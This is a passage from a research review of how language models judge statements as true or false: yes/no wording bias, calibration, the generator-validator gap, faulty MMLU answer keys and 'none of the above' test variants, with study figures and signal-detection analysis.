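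Post-training made the models worse at another task, judging whether German texts came from a person or an AI. It lowered the d′ of their answers by an average of 0.34. In many answers, the evidence for "AI" was stronger for human texts than for AI texts. Laubrock points out that no threshold can cause this reversal, because moving a threshold doesn't change the order of the texts. He notes that Villuri and colleagues (2026) attribute gaps between what models represent and what they answer to a miscalibrated threshold, which can't explain such cases.

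### Do models generally prefer "yes"?

Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, a habit called *acquiescence bias*. Its size is about 10% by one estimate. If language models had learned this habit from human text, it could explain the negative biases in the table.

In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested for acquiescence bias in five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. He asked 7,595 questions about English, German and Polish legal texts, wording each one in several ways. A neutral version might ask what kind of clause a text is and offer the answers "Valid" and "Void". The yes/no version would ask, "Is this clause valid?" A model with acquiescence bias should answer "Yes" to the yes/no version more often than it answers "Valid" to the neutral one.

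In English, the opposite happened. Depending on the model, "No" answers to the yes/no questions were 31% to 203% more common than equivalent answers to the neutral questions. GPT-4o gave the negative answer to 1,265 of the neutral questions and 2,145 of the yes/no questions, out of about 3,400. The other languages showed no clear pattern. In German, for example, "No" answers more than doubled for two models and became less common for two others, including GPT-4o.

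Braun's English results fit a tendency to reject the proposition better than his own explanation, that the models favour the word "no" whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. He notes that four of the five models also said "No" more often when the question began "Do you disagree", but he compares these answers with the wrong baseline. Answering "No" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid, so the number of "No" answers should match the number of "Valid" answers to the neutral question. GPT-4o gave the affirmative answer to 2,129 neutral questions but said "No" to only 1,476 of the "disagree" questions. The other four models also said "No" to fewer "disagree" questions than the number of neutral questions they answered affirmatively.

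Much of the effect may also come from the neutral question. For Llama 3.1 8B, the yes/no version produced 912 more negative answers in English than the neutral version, and 785 of these came from one task, which asked whether a contract clause caps liability. In the neutral version, the model had to answer "Cap" or "Uncapped". It answered "Cap" for all but five of the 1,246 clauses, although only half had a cap, so the yes/no version could add at most five positive answers.

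In the same task, bias depends strongly on wording. The percentages are the share of clauses that Llama 3.1 8B judged to have a cap, after allowing for the reversed meaning of the "disagree" question.

| Start of the question | With a cap | Without a cap | d′ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Does the clause specify..." | 66% | 7% | 1.92 | 0.54 |
| "Do you agree that..." | 88% | 15% | 2.20 | −0.08 |
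| "Don't you agree that..." | 99% | 41% | 2.41 | −0.98 |
| "Do you disagree that..." | 65% | 83% | −0.57 | −0.66 |

In the first three rows, the model distinguishes the two kinds of clause about equally well, but its bias ranges from clearly conservative to nearly as permissive as LLaMA 3 70B's on MMLU. In the last row, d′ is negative, which would happen if the model often answered as though the question had said "agree".

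Braun tested only one prompt for each wording, all on legal texts, so his results may not apply to medical or general knowledge. They do show that a universal yes-bias can't explain the accepted distractors, because GPT-4o leaned towards "true" on the filtered MMLU questions but towards rejection on English legal texts. Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested older models on 176 survey questions and found no consistent pattern either. But they turned those questions into yes/no form by adding phrases such as "don't you agree", which Braun criticises as ambiguous.

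### Questions, statements and solving first

Song and colleagues varied the wording of their true/false items in two ways. They proposed an answer either in a question ("Is the answer 23?") or in a statement ("The answer of the question is 23"), and they either asked for a verdict straight away or told the model to solve the problem first. Gemma 7B, which accepted nearly everything in the basic version, gave these results on the GSM8K word problems:

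| Wording | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | d′ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 98.3% | 10.0% | 0.85 | −1.70 |
| Statement | 93.0% | 23.3% | 0.75 | −1.10 |
| Question, solve first | 77.7% | 65.0% | 1.15 | −0.19 |
| Statement, solve first | 90.0% | 29.7% | 0.75 | −0.91 |

Telling Gemma to solve the problem first removed most of its bias when the item was a question, but improved its discrimination only slightly. The instruction had little effect when the item was a statement. A researcher would have found extreme yes-bias using only the first wording, but almost none using only the third.

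Changing the question to a statement affected other models differently. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B accepted more correct answers (78.3% instead of 73.7%) but rejected fewer wrong ones (80.7% instead of 86.3%), so the change mainly lowered its threshold for accepting an answer. GPT-4o hardly changed on these problems. On the bAbI puzzles, GPT-3.5's acceptance of correct answers rose from 16.3% to 67.0%, while its rejection of wrong answers fell only from 92.7% to 87.3%. Its d′ rose from 0.47 to 1.58, so the statement form improved its discrimination and also made it less conservative.

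The answer words also affect judgements. When Song and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for "Yes or No" instead of "True or False", it accepted 49.0% of correct GSM8K answers in question form, down from 75.7%. The difference nearly disappeared when the model solved the problem first (80.0% and 80.3%). They give these figures only for correct answers, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from a higher threshold for accepting any answer. But a preference for the word "yes" would have raised acceptance, not lowered it.

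An experiment with only one wording can't show how often a model accepts wrong options in general. A stronger test would ask about each option in several wordings, including some where the model must answer "No" to accept an option, and report hits (correct options accepted) and false alarms (wrong options accepted) for each wording.

### P(True) and calibration

Some older results seem to show that language models are good at judging statements. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave Anthropic's models a question and a proposed answer, then asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. *P(True)* is the probability a model assigned to (A). They built a test set from multiple-choice questions by pairing each correct option with a randomly chosen incorrect one, so half of the proposed answers were correct.

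Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well *calibrated* on this set. When it gave an answer a P(True) of about 70%, the answer was correct about 70% of the time. It was overconfident only near 0% and 100%.

A well-calibrated model can still give many wrong verdicts. If it gives ten answers a P(True) of 60% and a researcher counts anything over 50% as "true", about four of the ten verdicts will be wrong. A model that gave every answer 50% would be perfectly calibrated on a set where half the answers are true, but its d′ would be zero.

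The balance of the set matters as well. Converted four-option questions contain three times as many distractors per key as the set that Kadavath and colleagues used. If the model gives each statement the same P(True) as before, the share of correct answers among those with a P(True) of *p* falls from *p* to

*p* / (*p* + 3(1 − *p*)).

A statement with a P(True) of 60% has only a 33% chance of being true. The model would have to raise its threshold from 50% to 75% for statements just above the threshold to be more likely true than false, and nothing in a single converted item indicates this.

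A researcher could state in the prompt what share of the items belongs to each class, but models may not use this information properly. When Laubrock tested this, models adjusted their answers too little before post-training, and most adjusted them too much after it.

Kadavath and colleagues also tested versions of their models trained to be helpful and harmless assistants. These were badly calibrated, but dividing the logarithms of their answer probabilities by 2.5 and rescaling the resulting probabilities to sum to 1 largely fixed the problem. This makes extreme probabilities more moderate without changing which answer is most probable, so it could make a model's confidence in its true/false verdicts much more accurate without correcting any wrong verdicts.

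Models had more trouble judging answers they had written themselves. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True), the probability a model gives to an answer being true, was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them improved its judgements, especially for short answers. The other attempts gave it something to compare the answer with, which it lacks when a multiple-choice question is converted into separate true/false questions.

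### The generator-validator gap

The conflict between choosing an option and judging it resembles a more general conflict between writing an answer and checking it, which researchers call the *generator-validator gap*. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) report in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* that in September 2023 ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, then said "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15.

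Measuring the gap only by how often a model approves its own answers would give a perfect score to a model that approved everything. On some tasks, the model therefore also wrote deliberately wrong answers, which it should then reject. On others, it had to pick its own answer from two options in random order. GPT-4 was consistent 75.8% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. It scored 95.3% on trivia questions, where it chose between two answers, and 75.6% on arithmetic, where it judged a single one. But the tasks differ in too many other ways to show that choosing is easier, and one of the choice tasks had the lowest score, 52.0%.

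This measure covers only the answers that a model writes. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) also included answers that the model could have written but didn't. For each candidate answer, they calculated two log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of a probability to its complement). One used the probability of the answer's first token when the model had to complete a sentence such as "A poodle is a kind of". The other compared "Yes" with "No" when the model was asked whether a poodle is a mammal. They calculated the correlation between the two across all candidates, where 1 means perfect agreement.

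For Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, the correlation between the yes/no log-odds and the probability of writing each answer was 0.76 on category questions. It was only 0.55 among the true candidates and 0.45 among the false ones. Much of the overall agreement therefore came from the difference between true and false candidates. RankAlign, a training method that brings the two measures closer to ranking answers in the same order, raised the correlation to 0.94 overall, 0.88 among true candidates and 0.89 among false ones.

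Agreement didn't make the yes/no judgements more accurate. A true candidate had a higher yes-score than a false one 97.0% of the time before training and 93.5% afterwards. On a task about synonyms, the correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.77, but the model became far less likely to write a correct synonym itself. The experiments covered only models with 2 or 3 billion parameters.

The correlation also doesn't measure whether yes-scores fall on the correct side of the threshold. Adding the same amount to every yes-score leaves the correlation unchanged, so a model could have a correlation of 1 and still accept every distractor. And because Rodriguez and colleagues calculated the correlation across many questions at once, a high value doesn't guarantee that the key ranks first on each question.

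*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), co-written by three of the four RankAlign researchers, raises the more basic objection that the probability of writing an answer reflects how common the phrase is as well as whether it is correct. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" both name a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart. A good judge should accept both, but a model should be much more likely to write the first. Correct answers also compete for probability. There are seven noble gases, and a model asked for an example can rarely write "oganesson" even if it would judge all seven correct with certainty.

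To correct for this, they also prompt the model for an incorrect answer, and subtract a phrase's log probability under that prompt from its log probability when the prompt asks for a correct answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model writes "heart attack" 60% of the time when asked for the correct term and 0.6% of the time when asked for an incorrect one, and writes "myocardial infarction" 2% and 0.02% of the time. Both ratios are 100, so the corrected scores are equal.

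They derive this correction for an idealised agent that never writes an answer it considers incorrect when asked for a correct one, and never does the reverse. They acknowledge that language models aren't such agents, and that how a model responds when asked for wrong answers may be a poor guide to how common a phrase is. Training with corrected scores still raised the correlation by up to 27 percentage points over the best earlier method, on tasks that included writing code and following instructions.

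The objection is weaker when a model picks a letter from a list, because the model doesn't have to write the option's text. The objection matters when a researcher ranks options by the probability of their wording and compares the ranking with the yes-scores. A model might be less likely to write "myocardial infarction" than a common but incorrect term, even if it would correctly accept the first and reject the second.

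## Faulty answer keys and options that do not convert to statements

A model that accepts a distractor is mistaken only if the distractor is false. The answer key doesn't guarantee that it is false, because the key only identifies which option earns the mark. Wang and colleagues report no screening of the options beyond skipping those like "None of the above". Some of the distractors their models accepted may therefore have been true, or too vague to be either true or false.

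### Questions that ask for the best answer

The Guillain-Barré question showed that a distractor can be a somewhat likely diagnosis. The *NBME Item-Writing Guide* (Billings, DeRuchie and colleagues, 2021) also gives a question about treatment. A 58-year-old man with diabetes has a swollen, painful knee, and crystals in the joint fluid point to pseudogout. The candidate must choose the most appropriate drug from allopurinol, betamethasone, ibuprofen, infliximab and levofloxacin.

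The keyed answer is ibuprofen, but doctors also treat pseudogout with corticosteroids such as betamethasone. Corticosteroids raise blood sugar, which is a reason to rank betamethasone lower for this patient, but not to call it wrong. "Yes" is therefore a defensible answer when a model is asked, "Is betamethasone an appropriate treatment for this man?"

As with the diagnosis question, the key can still be valid, because ibuprofen only has to be better than the other four drugs. The exam writer never had to decide whether each of those four is clearly appropriate or clearly inappropriate, as a true/false item requires.

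Keeping the word "most" in the converted item doesn't solve the problem. Answering "Is betamethasone the most appropriate drug?" requires comparing betamethasone with drugs the item doesn't name. Billings and colleagues advise authors to write questions that a candidate can usually answer with the options covered, so a model might come up with ibuprofen unaided and correctly answer no. But it would then be comparing betamethasone with every drug it has learned about, including colchicine, another common treatment for pseudogout that isn't on the list. A model that ranks colchicine first would have a reason to reject even the key.

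Asking whether an option is the best answer has a definite meaning only when the other options are listed. A valid answer key identifies the best option, but it doesn't establish whether each distractor is true or false as a statement.

### Other questions that convert badly

Some questions have two correct options. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, found a logic question whose answer key accepts (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C but not F ∧ L ∧ ¬C. The symbols ∧ and ¬ mean "and" and "not". The brackets don't change the meaning, so a model that accepts both formulas is right.

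Other questions have the wrong key. In one of MMLU's virology questions, the keyed answer is to send the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola. If one of the distractors is a better answer, a model that accepts it will lose credit for a correct judgment.

Wang and colleagues' filter should have removed most questions with a wrong key, because it kept only those on which the model always chose the keyed answer. It is less effective at removing questions with two correct options, since a model may consistently choose the one marked correct.

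An option can also refer to other options, as in "A and C only", an example from *Pushback in a Haystack* that is meaningless without options A and C. The options that Wang and colleagues skipped are fairly rare. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) found a "None of the above" option in 352 of the 14,042 questions in MMLU's test set, or 2.5%.

Some questions don't form a complete statement without their list of options. *Pushback in a Haystack* cites "All of the following are examples of connective tissue EXCEPT". Adding "bone" produces a sentence about a list that the model isn't given. "Bone is a connective tissue" can be judged without the list, but this rewording reverses the correct answers. Bone is a distractor in the original question because it is a connective tissue, so the new statement is true. A researcher who forgot to reverse the labels would count every correct "yes"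 as an accepted distractor.

Questions of the form "Which of the following statements is correct?" are much easier to convert, because each option is already a statement. Washington University in St. Louis' *Writing Assessment Questions* calls them thinly veiled true/false questions and advises against them in exams. But even a complete statement can be too vague to judge. Billings and colleagues give the example that the incidence of cystic fibrosis is 1 in 2,000. Experts would want to know which country and ethnic groups this refers to.

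### How many MMLU questions are faulty

Gema and colleagues created MMLU-Redux by having 14 experts re-examine 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject. The experts checked whether the question and options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether the answer key listed that option. After weighting the subjects by size, Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions are faulty. In virology, the experts found faults in 57 of the 100 questions.

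| Fault | Estimated share of MMLU | Virology questions, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% | 14 |
| Unclear options | 0.44% | 2 |
| No correct option | 0.62% | 4 |
| Several correct options | 1.54% | 4 |
| Wrong key | 1.42% | 33 |
| **Total** | **6.49%** | **57** |

Virology has little effect on the overall rate because it has only 166 questions. Professional law has 1,534, and 11 of the 100 that the experts examined had several correct options. Those 11 questions account for nearly four-fifths of the estimated overall rate of 1.54%. That makes the estimate rough, because a different sample of 100 law questions could easily have contained 6 or 16 such questions.

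The 6.49% error rate can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's 27% acceptance rate, because the first is a share of questions and the second is a share of distractors. GPT-4o accepted about 81 distractors per 100 questions. If the filtered questions had the average error rate, six or seven in every 100 would be faulty. Even if GPT-4o had been right to accept every distractor in those questions, that would account for only about 19 of the 81, and its acceptance rate on the remaining questions would still be about 22%. If each question with a wrong key or several correct options had just one true distractor, the faults would account for only about three acceptances.

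This comparison is inconclusive because the experts checked whether more than one option could serve as the answer, not whether each distractor was false on its own. The pseudogout question is sound by the standard they used. The experts found no fault in 99 of the 100 professional medicine questions, even though partly true distractors are to be expected in that subject. MMLU could therefore contain many more defensible distractors than its error rate suggests.

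Defensible distractors are unlikely to explain all the results, though, because the models differed so much. LLaMA 3 70B accepted 58% of distractors, while GPT-4o accepted 27%. If every distractor GPT-4o accepted was defensible, and such distractors were equally common in the questions LLaMA 3 70B faced, they would explain only 27 of the 58 percentage points. This is a rough calculation, because GPT-4o may also have rejected some defensible distractors.

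### Selecting questions that make self-contained statements

*Pushback in a Haystack*, from October 2026, used a stricter selection to turn the multilingual edition of MMLU into statements. The researchers kept only questions in which an option completes a sentence or fills a blank, such as "Beijing is the capital of ...". They then narrowed the selection in three more steps:

| Requirement | Questions left |
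|---|---|
| An option completes a sentence or fills a blank | 3,423 |
| Each statement has at most 500 characters | 3,238 |
| Each statement is self-contained | 2,541 |
| The question is usable in all five languages | 1,756 |

The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether statements were self-contained. They removed questions whose options depended on one another, questions with "EXCEPT", and questions about which option was "most" likely. This eliminated 697 of 3,238 questions, or 22%, even though all of them already had a convenient format. If a similar share of Wang and colleagues' questions had these problems, they would be a bigger concern than the faults in MMLU-Redux.

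The researchers assumed that the key makes a true statement and the other three options make false ones, so a question with a wrong key or two correct options can pass every step of the selection.

Filters designed for free-text questions don't check whether the options convert to statements. Raman and colleagues reduced MMLU-Pro from 12,032 questions to 7,130 by removing those that mentioned the options or ended in an incomplete sentence. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) kept about 5,500 after a language model rated how well each question could be answered without its options.

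Many of the discarded questions would convert well. "Which of the following statements is correct?" makes no sense without its list, but each option can become a true/false item. A free-text filter might also keep a question that converts badly, such as "What is the most appropriate drug?" The screening instructions for *SuperGPQA* (2025), a collection of graduate-level questions, are more useful here because they flag negative questions and those containing "most", on the grounds that the distractors often meet the condition too.

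### Changes in wording

Joining a question to an option can leave capital letters and full stops in the wrong places. *Pushback in a Haystack* corrected these errors, and some evidence suggests that such details matter.

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) changed the form of statements but not their meaning, by adding typos or stray punctuation, rearranging the words in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translating them into French or Spanish. They then trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using the internal states of ten Llama, Gemma and OLMo models. Because they trained new probes on the altered statements, a worse result can't just mean that a probe trained on ordinary text failed on unusual text.

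Separation here is the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, which is 50% by chance. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was at least 96% on a set of simple factual statements. Separation fell as the model assigned lower probability to the altered text. Translation reduced it sharply even though the translated text was no less probable.

Among the four collections tested with this model, MMLU showed the steepest decline. Separation was better on the MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly, but it declined about as fast as on the full set. A correct choice therefore did not indicate that the separation would hold when the form changed. The size of the decline is uncertain because Haller and colleagues give the slope for MMLU as −1.76 in one analysis and −0.53 in another, apparently for the same model and type of probe.

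Converting a question always changes its form, and a clumsy conversion could make it harder for a model to tell true options from false ones. This would lower d′, whereas the yes/no wordings discussed earlier sometimes moved only the threshold. But most of the alterations Haller and colleagues tested were harsher than any a careful researcher would make, and they didn't test natural paraphrases, which are much closer to conversion. Their results are a good reason to write converted items as ordinary sentences and try several wordings, but they don't show that rewording caused models to accept distractors.

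### An audit of every option

To find out how many accepted distractors are really errors, researchers would have to check the converted items themselves:

1. Write out every item exactly as the model will receive it.
2. Have at least two subject experts label each item true, false or ambiguous. They may consult reference works, but don't show them the key, the other options or the model's answers.
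3. Ask a third expert to help settle disagreements, and count any item that remains in dispute as ambiguous.
4. Remove ambiguous items and correct any wrong labels. For the all-options-correct rate, remove the whole question if any of its options is ambiguous.
5. Report the results before and after these changes, with the number of items in each case.

Experts who check questions for faults often disagree. For *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), a test of knowledge about British public health guidance, two experts checked 150 generated questions for faults such as having several equally valid options. They agreed on 81%, but their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement. A panel of both reviewers and a third expert resolved the disagreements.

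The experts should label all the distractors, including those the model rejected. If they examined only the accepted ones, they could find cases where the model was wrongly marked as mistaken, but they would miss any true statements it had rejected.

Suppose a model accepts 81 of 300 distractors (27%) and the experts find 60 of the 300 ambiguous. If the model accepted 45 of those 60, it accepted 36 of the other 240, so excluding the ambiguous items lowers its acceptance rate to 15%, and they caused much of the apparent problem. If it accepted only 16 of the 60, the rate stays at 27%, and the ambiguous items caused almost none of the problem.

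Gema and colleagues compared scores in this way for whole questions. GPT-4o's accuracy in virology rose from 60% to 91% when they counted only the sound questions. They also report that GPT-4's accuracy in human sexuality fell from 91% to 43%, which can't be right if both figures come from the same answers. The experts found faults in only 17 of the 100 questions they examined, so leaving those out couldn't lower a score of 91% below about 85%. Publishing the number of correct answers would have made the mistake easier to spot.

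Language models could reduce the work by flagging suspicious options for experts to check. Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged options for *MMLU-Pro* (2024), and experts found 1,953 correct options marked as incorrect among the questions derived from MMLU. Most of these faults probably came from the distractors added to expand each question to ten options, so the number is weak evidence about the original MMLU. Experts who see only flagged options will miss whatever the model overlooks. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) still found MMLU-Pro questions with more than one correct answer.

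Balepur and colleagues also tested whether language models could detect 19 kinds of writing fault, such as implausible distractors or more than one correct answer. On benchmark questions, GPT-5 agreed with human labels 81% of the time. A program that never reported a fault would have agreed 74% of the time, so GPT-5 cannot replace the experts.

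## Questions with no correct option or several

True/false conversion takes each option out of its list, and some options make little sense on their own. A researcher can also keep the list and test absolute judgement by asking a question with no correct option or several correct ones.

Suppose "None of the above" (NOTA) replaces Canberra in the question about Australia's capital, leaving Sydney, Melbourne and Perth as the other options. A model that only ranks the cities will pick Sydney, which has the most support of the three. To pick NOTA, it has to judge Sydney false too. In the earlier invented example, Sydney's support was 0.7, above the threshold of 0.5, so the model would answer the original question correctly in all 24 orders but get this one wrong.

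A correct choice of "none of the above" (NOTA) shows only that the model rejected the listed cities. A model that thinks Australia's capital is Adelaide would also be marked correct if Adelaide weren't listed.

Suppose the question is "Which of these cities are state capitals?", with the original four options. Sydney, Melbourne and Perth are state capitals, but Canberra isn't. A model can rank Canberra last and still select only one or two cities, because the ranking doesn't determine how many to select.

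Neither format solves questions that ask for the best answer. If "none of the above" replaces ibuprofen in the pseudogout question, betamethasone may become the most appropriate drug on the list, so a model that picks it hasn't clearly made a mistake.

### Replacing the correct option with NOTA

According to *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Kadavath and colleagues put "none of the above" into MMLU questions in 2022, and models of every size scored much lower and were less well calibrated. But the change doesn't suit every MMLU question, and Wang and colleagues point out that the experiment didn't account for models changing their answers when the options are reordered.

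Wang and colleagues therefore used only the questions that a model had answered correctly in every order. They replaced the correct option with NOTA and asked again, both with and without solved examples in the prompt. The first two columns of figures show how often each model picked NOTA on the MMLU questions. The last column, calculated from the true/false scores reported earlier, shows the possible range for the share of questions on which the model rejected all three distractors when asked about each separately.

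| Model | NOTA chosen, no examples | NOTA chosen, with examples | All three distractors rejected separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 17.2% | 6.7% | 0–52.5% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 18.3% | 19.1% | 0–43.7% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 22.6% | 31.3% | 0–41.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 48.5% | 5.5–68.5% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 24.7% | 40.3% | 0–58.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.6% | 50.6% | 0–65.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 68.6% | 19–73.0% |

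Without examples, five of the seven models scored below the 25% that random guessing would give, on questions they had always answered correctly before the change. Results were similar on the medical questions, where GPT-4o scored 60.1% and LLaMA 3 70B scored 24.9%.

If a model applied the same threshold in both tests, it would pick NOTA on exactly the questions where it rejects all three distractors when judging them separately. Every score without examples lies inside the corresponding range, so a single threshold could explain them. But the ranges are so wide that this is a weak test. Wang and colleagues could have run a much stronger test by comparing the two sets of answers question by question.

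The scores with examples are harder to interpret, because NOTA was the correct answer in the examples too. A program that copied the answer from the examples would score 100%. LLaMA 2 13B's score on MedMCQA instead fell from 12.3% without examples to 0.0% with them. A model that never picks NOTA after seeing it marked correct probably has some trouble with the format, since it's unlikely to judge a distractor true on every question.

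In a related test, Wang and colleagues replaced the correct option with meaningless tokens and told the model it could respond "no answer" if it thought no option was correct. GPT-4o did so on 59.5% of the MMLU questions and 60.0% of the medical ones, and GPT-4o mini did so on 32.8% and 32.6%. There are no figures for the open models because even LLaMA 3 70B struggled to follow the instruction.

GPT-4o mini picked "none of the above" (NOTA) on 50.6% of the MMLU questions when the prompt included examples. It rejected the same distractors much less often when it had to give an answer that wasn't listed. Its knowledge of the distractors was the same in both tests. The prompts differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that some of its failures had little to do with believing a distractor was correct.

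### NOTA as a wrong option

A program that always picks "none of the above" would get a perfect score on Wang and colleagues' first test. A high score is therefore good evidence of absolute judgement only if the model also avoids that option when the correct answer is listed.

The signal-detection model from earlier makes this trade-off precise. Suppose the model picks the best-supported option if its support exceeds the threshold *c*, and otherwise picks NOTA. When NOTA replaces the key, the model is right if all three distractors fall below the threshold, which has probability Φ(*c*)³. When NOTA replaces a distractor, the model is right if the key exceeds both the threshold and the two remaining distractors. The probability of that is

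∫<sub>*c*</sub><sup>∞</sup> φ(*x* − *d*) Φ(*x*)² d*x*.

With *d* = 2, the two scores move in opposite directions:

| Threshold *c* | Correct when NOTA replaces the key | Correct when NOTA replaces a distractor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 86% |
| 1 | 60% | 79% |
| 2 | 93% | 49% |

The model separates keys from distractors equally well in all three rows. Someone who saw only the middle column might conclude that the third version had far more knowledge than the first.

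*None of the Above, Less of the Right* measured both scores for 28 models released up to early 2025, which worked through each question before answering. It used only MMLU questions considered suitable for NOTA. This excluded questions whose options form a sequence, such as one on the name of an unborn vertebrate at a certain stage, with the choices zygote, blastocyst, embryo and fetus. When the correct answer, "fetus", is removed, "embryo" is the nearest stage and looks like a reasonable answer.

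GPT-4o did most of this screening. The study reports that GPT-4o agreed with human judges on 72.4% of a sample of 200 questions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. These figures can't both be right, because kappa is never higher than raw agreement. Some unsuitable questions may therefore have passed the screening.

| Model | Original question | NOTA replaces the key | NOTA replaces a distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
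| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.8% | 65.7% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.9% | 60.3% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.2% | 48.7% | 82.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.4% | 46.1% | 82.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 88.0% | 38.4% | 82.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.2% | 20.6% | 76.0% |
| **Average of 28 models** | **73.8%** | **35.0%** | **67.4%** |

Average accuracy fell by 38.8 percentage points when "none of the above" replaced the correct option, but by only 6.4 when it replaced an incorrect one. The presence of "none of the above" therefore explains little of the larger fall.

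The smaller fall occurred when NOTA was a wrong option. A model that ignored NOTA should have done slightly better on these questions than on the originals, because it would have had only two real distractors to beat, but all 28 models did worse. They presumably picked NOTA on some questions where the correct answer was available, so a blanket refusal to pick it can't be the whole explanation.

The last column also sets an upper limit on how often each model wrongly picked NOTA. When NOTA was incorrect, DeepSeek-V3 got 14.8% of the questions wrong, so it picked NOTA at most that often, compared with 65.7% of the time when NOTA was correct. That is good evidence that it could often tell whether the list contained the answer. Claude 3 Haiku picked NOTA 20.6% of the time when NOTA was correct and at most 24.0% of the time when it wasn't, which is no evidence of this ability.

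Students, like language models, can be less accurate when "none of the above" is the correct answer. In an experiment the study cites, their average score dropped from 61.4% to 41.8% in that case.

### Training a model to use NOTA

The study also trained three copies of LLaMA 3 8B Instruct, a small model from 2024. One copy was trained without NOTA questions. The other two had them included in their training, one learning from correct answers only and the other from pairs of right and wrong answers.

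| Training | Original question | NOTA replaces the key | NOTA replaces a distractor | Average of the two NOTA versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without NOTA | 63.2% | 28.5% | 64.1% | 46.3% |
| With NOTA, correct answers only | 62.5% | 49.5% | 55.0% | 52.3% |
| With NOTA, pairs of answers | 63.6% | 57.7% | 54.7% | 56.2% |

The study's conclusion gives the fall from 63.2% to 28.5% as its main finding, but these figures are for this one model, not for all 28.

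Training on pairs of answers doubled the score on questions where "none of the above" (NOTA) was correct, but lowered the score by 9.4 points where NOTA was wrong. Training on correct answers alone raised the first score less and lowered the second by almost as much. Part of the improvement therefore came from picking NOTA more often. But training on pairs also raised the average of the two scores by about ten points, which picking NOTA more often wouldn't easily do by itself. A program that always picked NOTA would average 50%, more than the copy trained without NOTA and less than the other two.

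The result was similar on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions not used in training. When NOTA was the correct answer, the copy trained on pairs scored 38.9% and the copy trained without NOTA scored 18.2%. When NOTA was a wrong option, they scored 30.0% and 39.0%, respectively.

### Replacing a random option

Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *WiCkeD*, combined questions where "none of the above" is correct with questions where it is wrong. They replaced a randomly chosen option with "none of the above", which makes it the correct answer to a four-option question one time in four. They left unchanged the questions that a classifier identified as asking for the best answer, about 20% of MMLU. Average accuracy across 18 open models fell from 70.8% to 58.5%.

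NOTA is the correct answer to only a minority of these questions, which may explain why this fall is much smaller than the 38.8 points in the 28-model study. Take a model that answers 70.8% of four-option questions correctly and never picks NOTA. If NOTA replaces one option in every question, and that option is the correct one in a quarter of them, the model loses all its correct answers on that quarter, or 17.7 points. It regains some of these points on the other questions, where it has one fewer distractor to choose from. An average fall of 12 points could therefore come from models that hardly ever pick NOTA. Separate scores for the questions that kept their original correct option and those that lost it would have shown whether the models rarely picked NOTA.

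Elhady and colleagues also report that working through the questions didn't help. On MMLU and related collections, the average fall for 14 models was 5.6 points when they answered directly and 5.2 when they reasoned first. But this average combines two opposite changes:

| Models | Average fall, direct answer | Average fall, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| 6 base models | 6.7 points | 8.2 points |
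| 6 instruction-tuned models | 5.0 points | 3.3 points |
| 2 small reasoning models | 4.2 points | 2.3 points |

Reasoning seems to have helped the models that people would use as assistants. However, the groups are small, and the accuracy of three larger commercial models fell when they reasoned first, by 3.9 points for GPT-4o, 7.8 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 8.2 for GPT-4o mini.

### Models from 2025

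Mancoridis and Hitzig included a "none of the above" (NOTA) test in their study of whether models agree with themselves. The model rewrites a question so that all the listed options become wrong, and adds NOTA as a fifth option. In the example from their prompt, "What is 3 + 5?" becomes "What is 3 + 15?", while the options stay at 8, 9 and 10. The model then answers the rewritten question. The test counts only questions whose original version the model answered correctly.

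A model that guesses among five options picks NOTA 20% of the time, so the correction for chance mentioned earlier turns the share of correct choices, *p*, into

(*p* − 0.2)/0.8.

Guessing therefore scores 0, and a model that avoids NOTA scores below that.

| Model | Corrected score | Standard error | Number of correct choices that fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.71 | 0.15 | 10 of 13 |
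| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 4 of 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 5 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 4 of 13 |

The last column is reconstructed from the other two and implies that each score is based on only about 9 to 14 questions. Gemini did better than guessing, but the other three models' scores are too uncertain to rank, and those of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are consistent with guessing.

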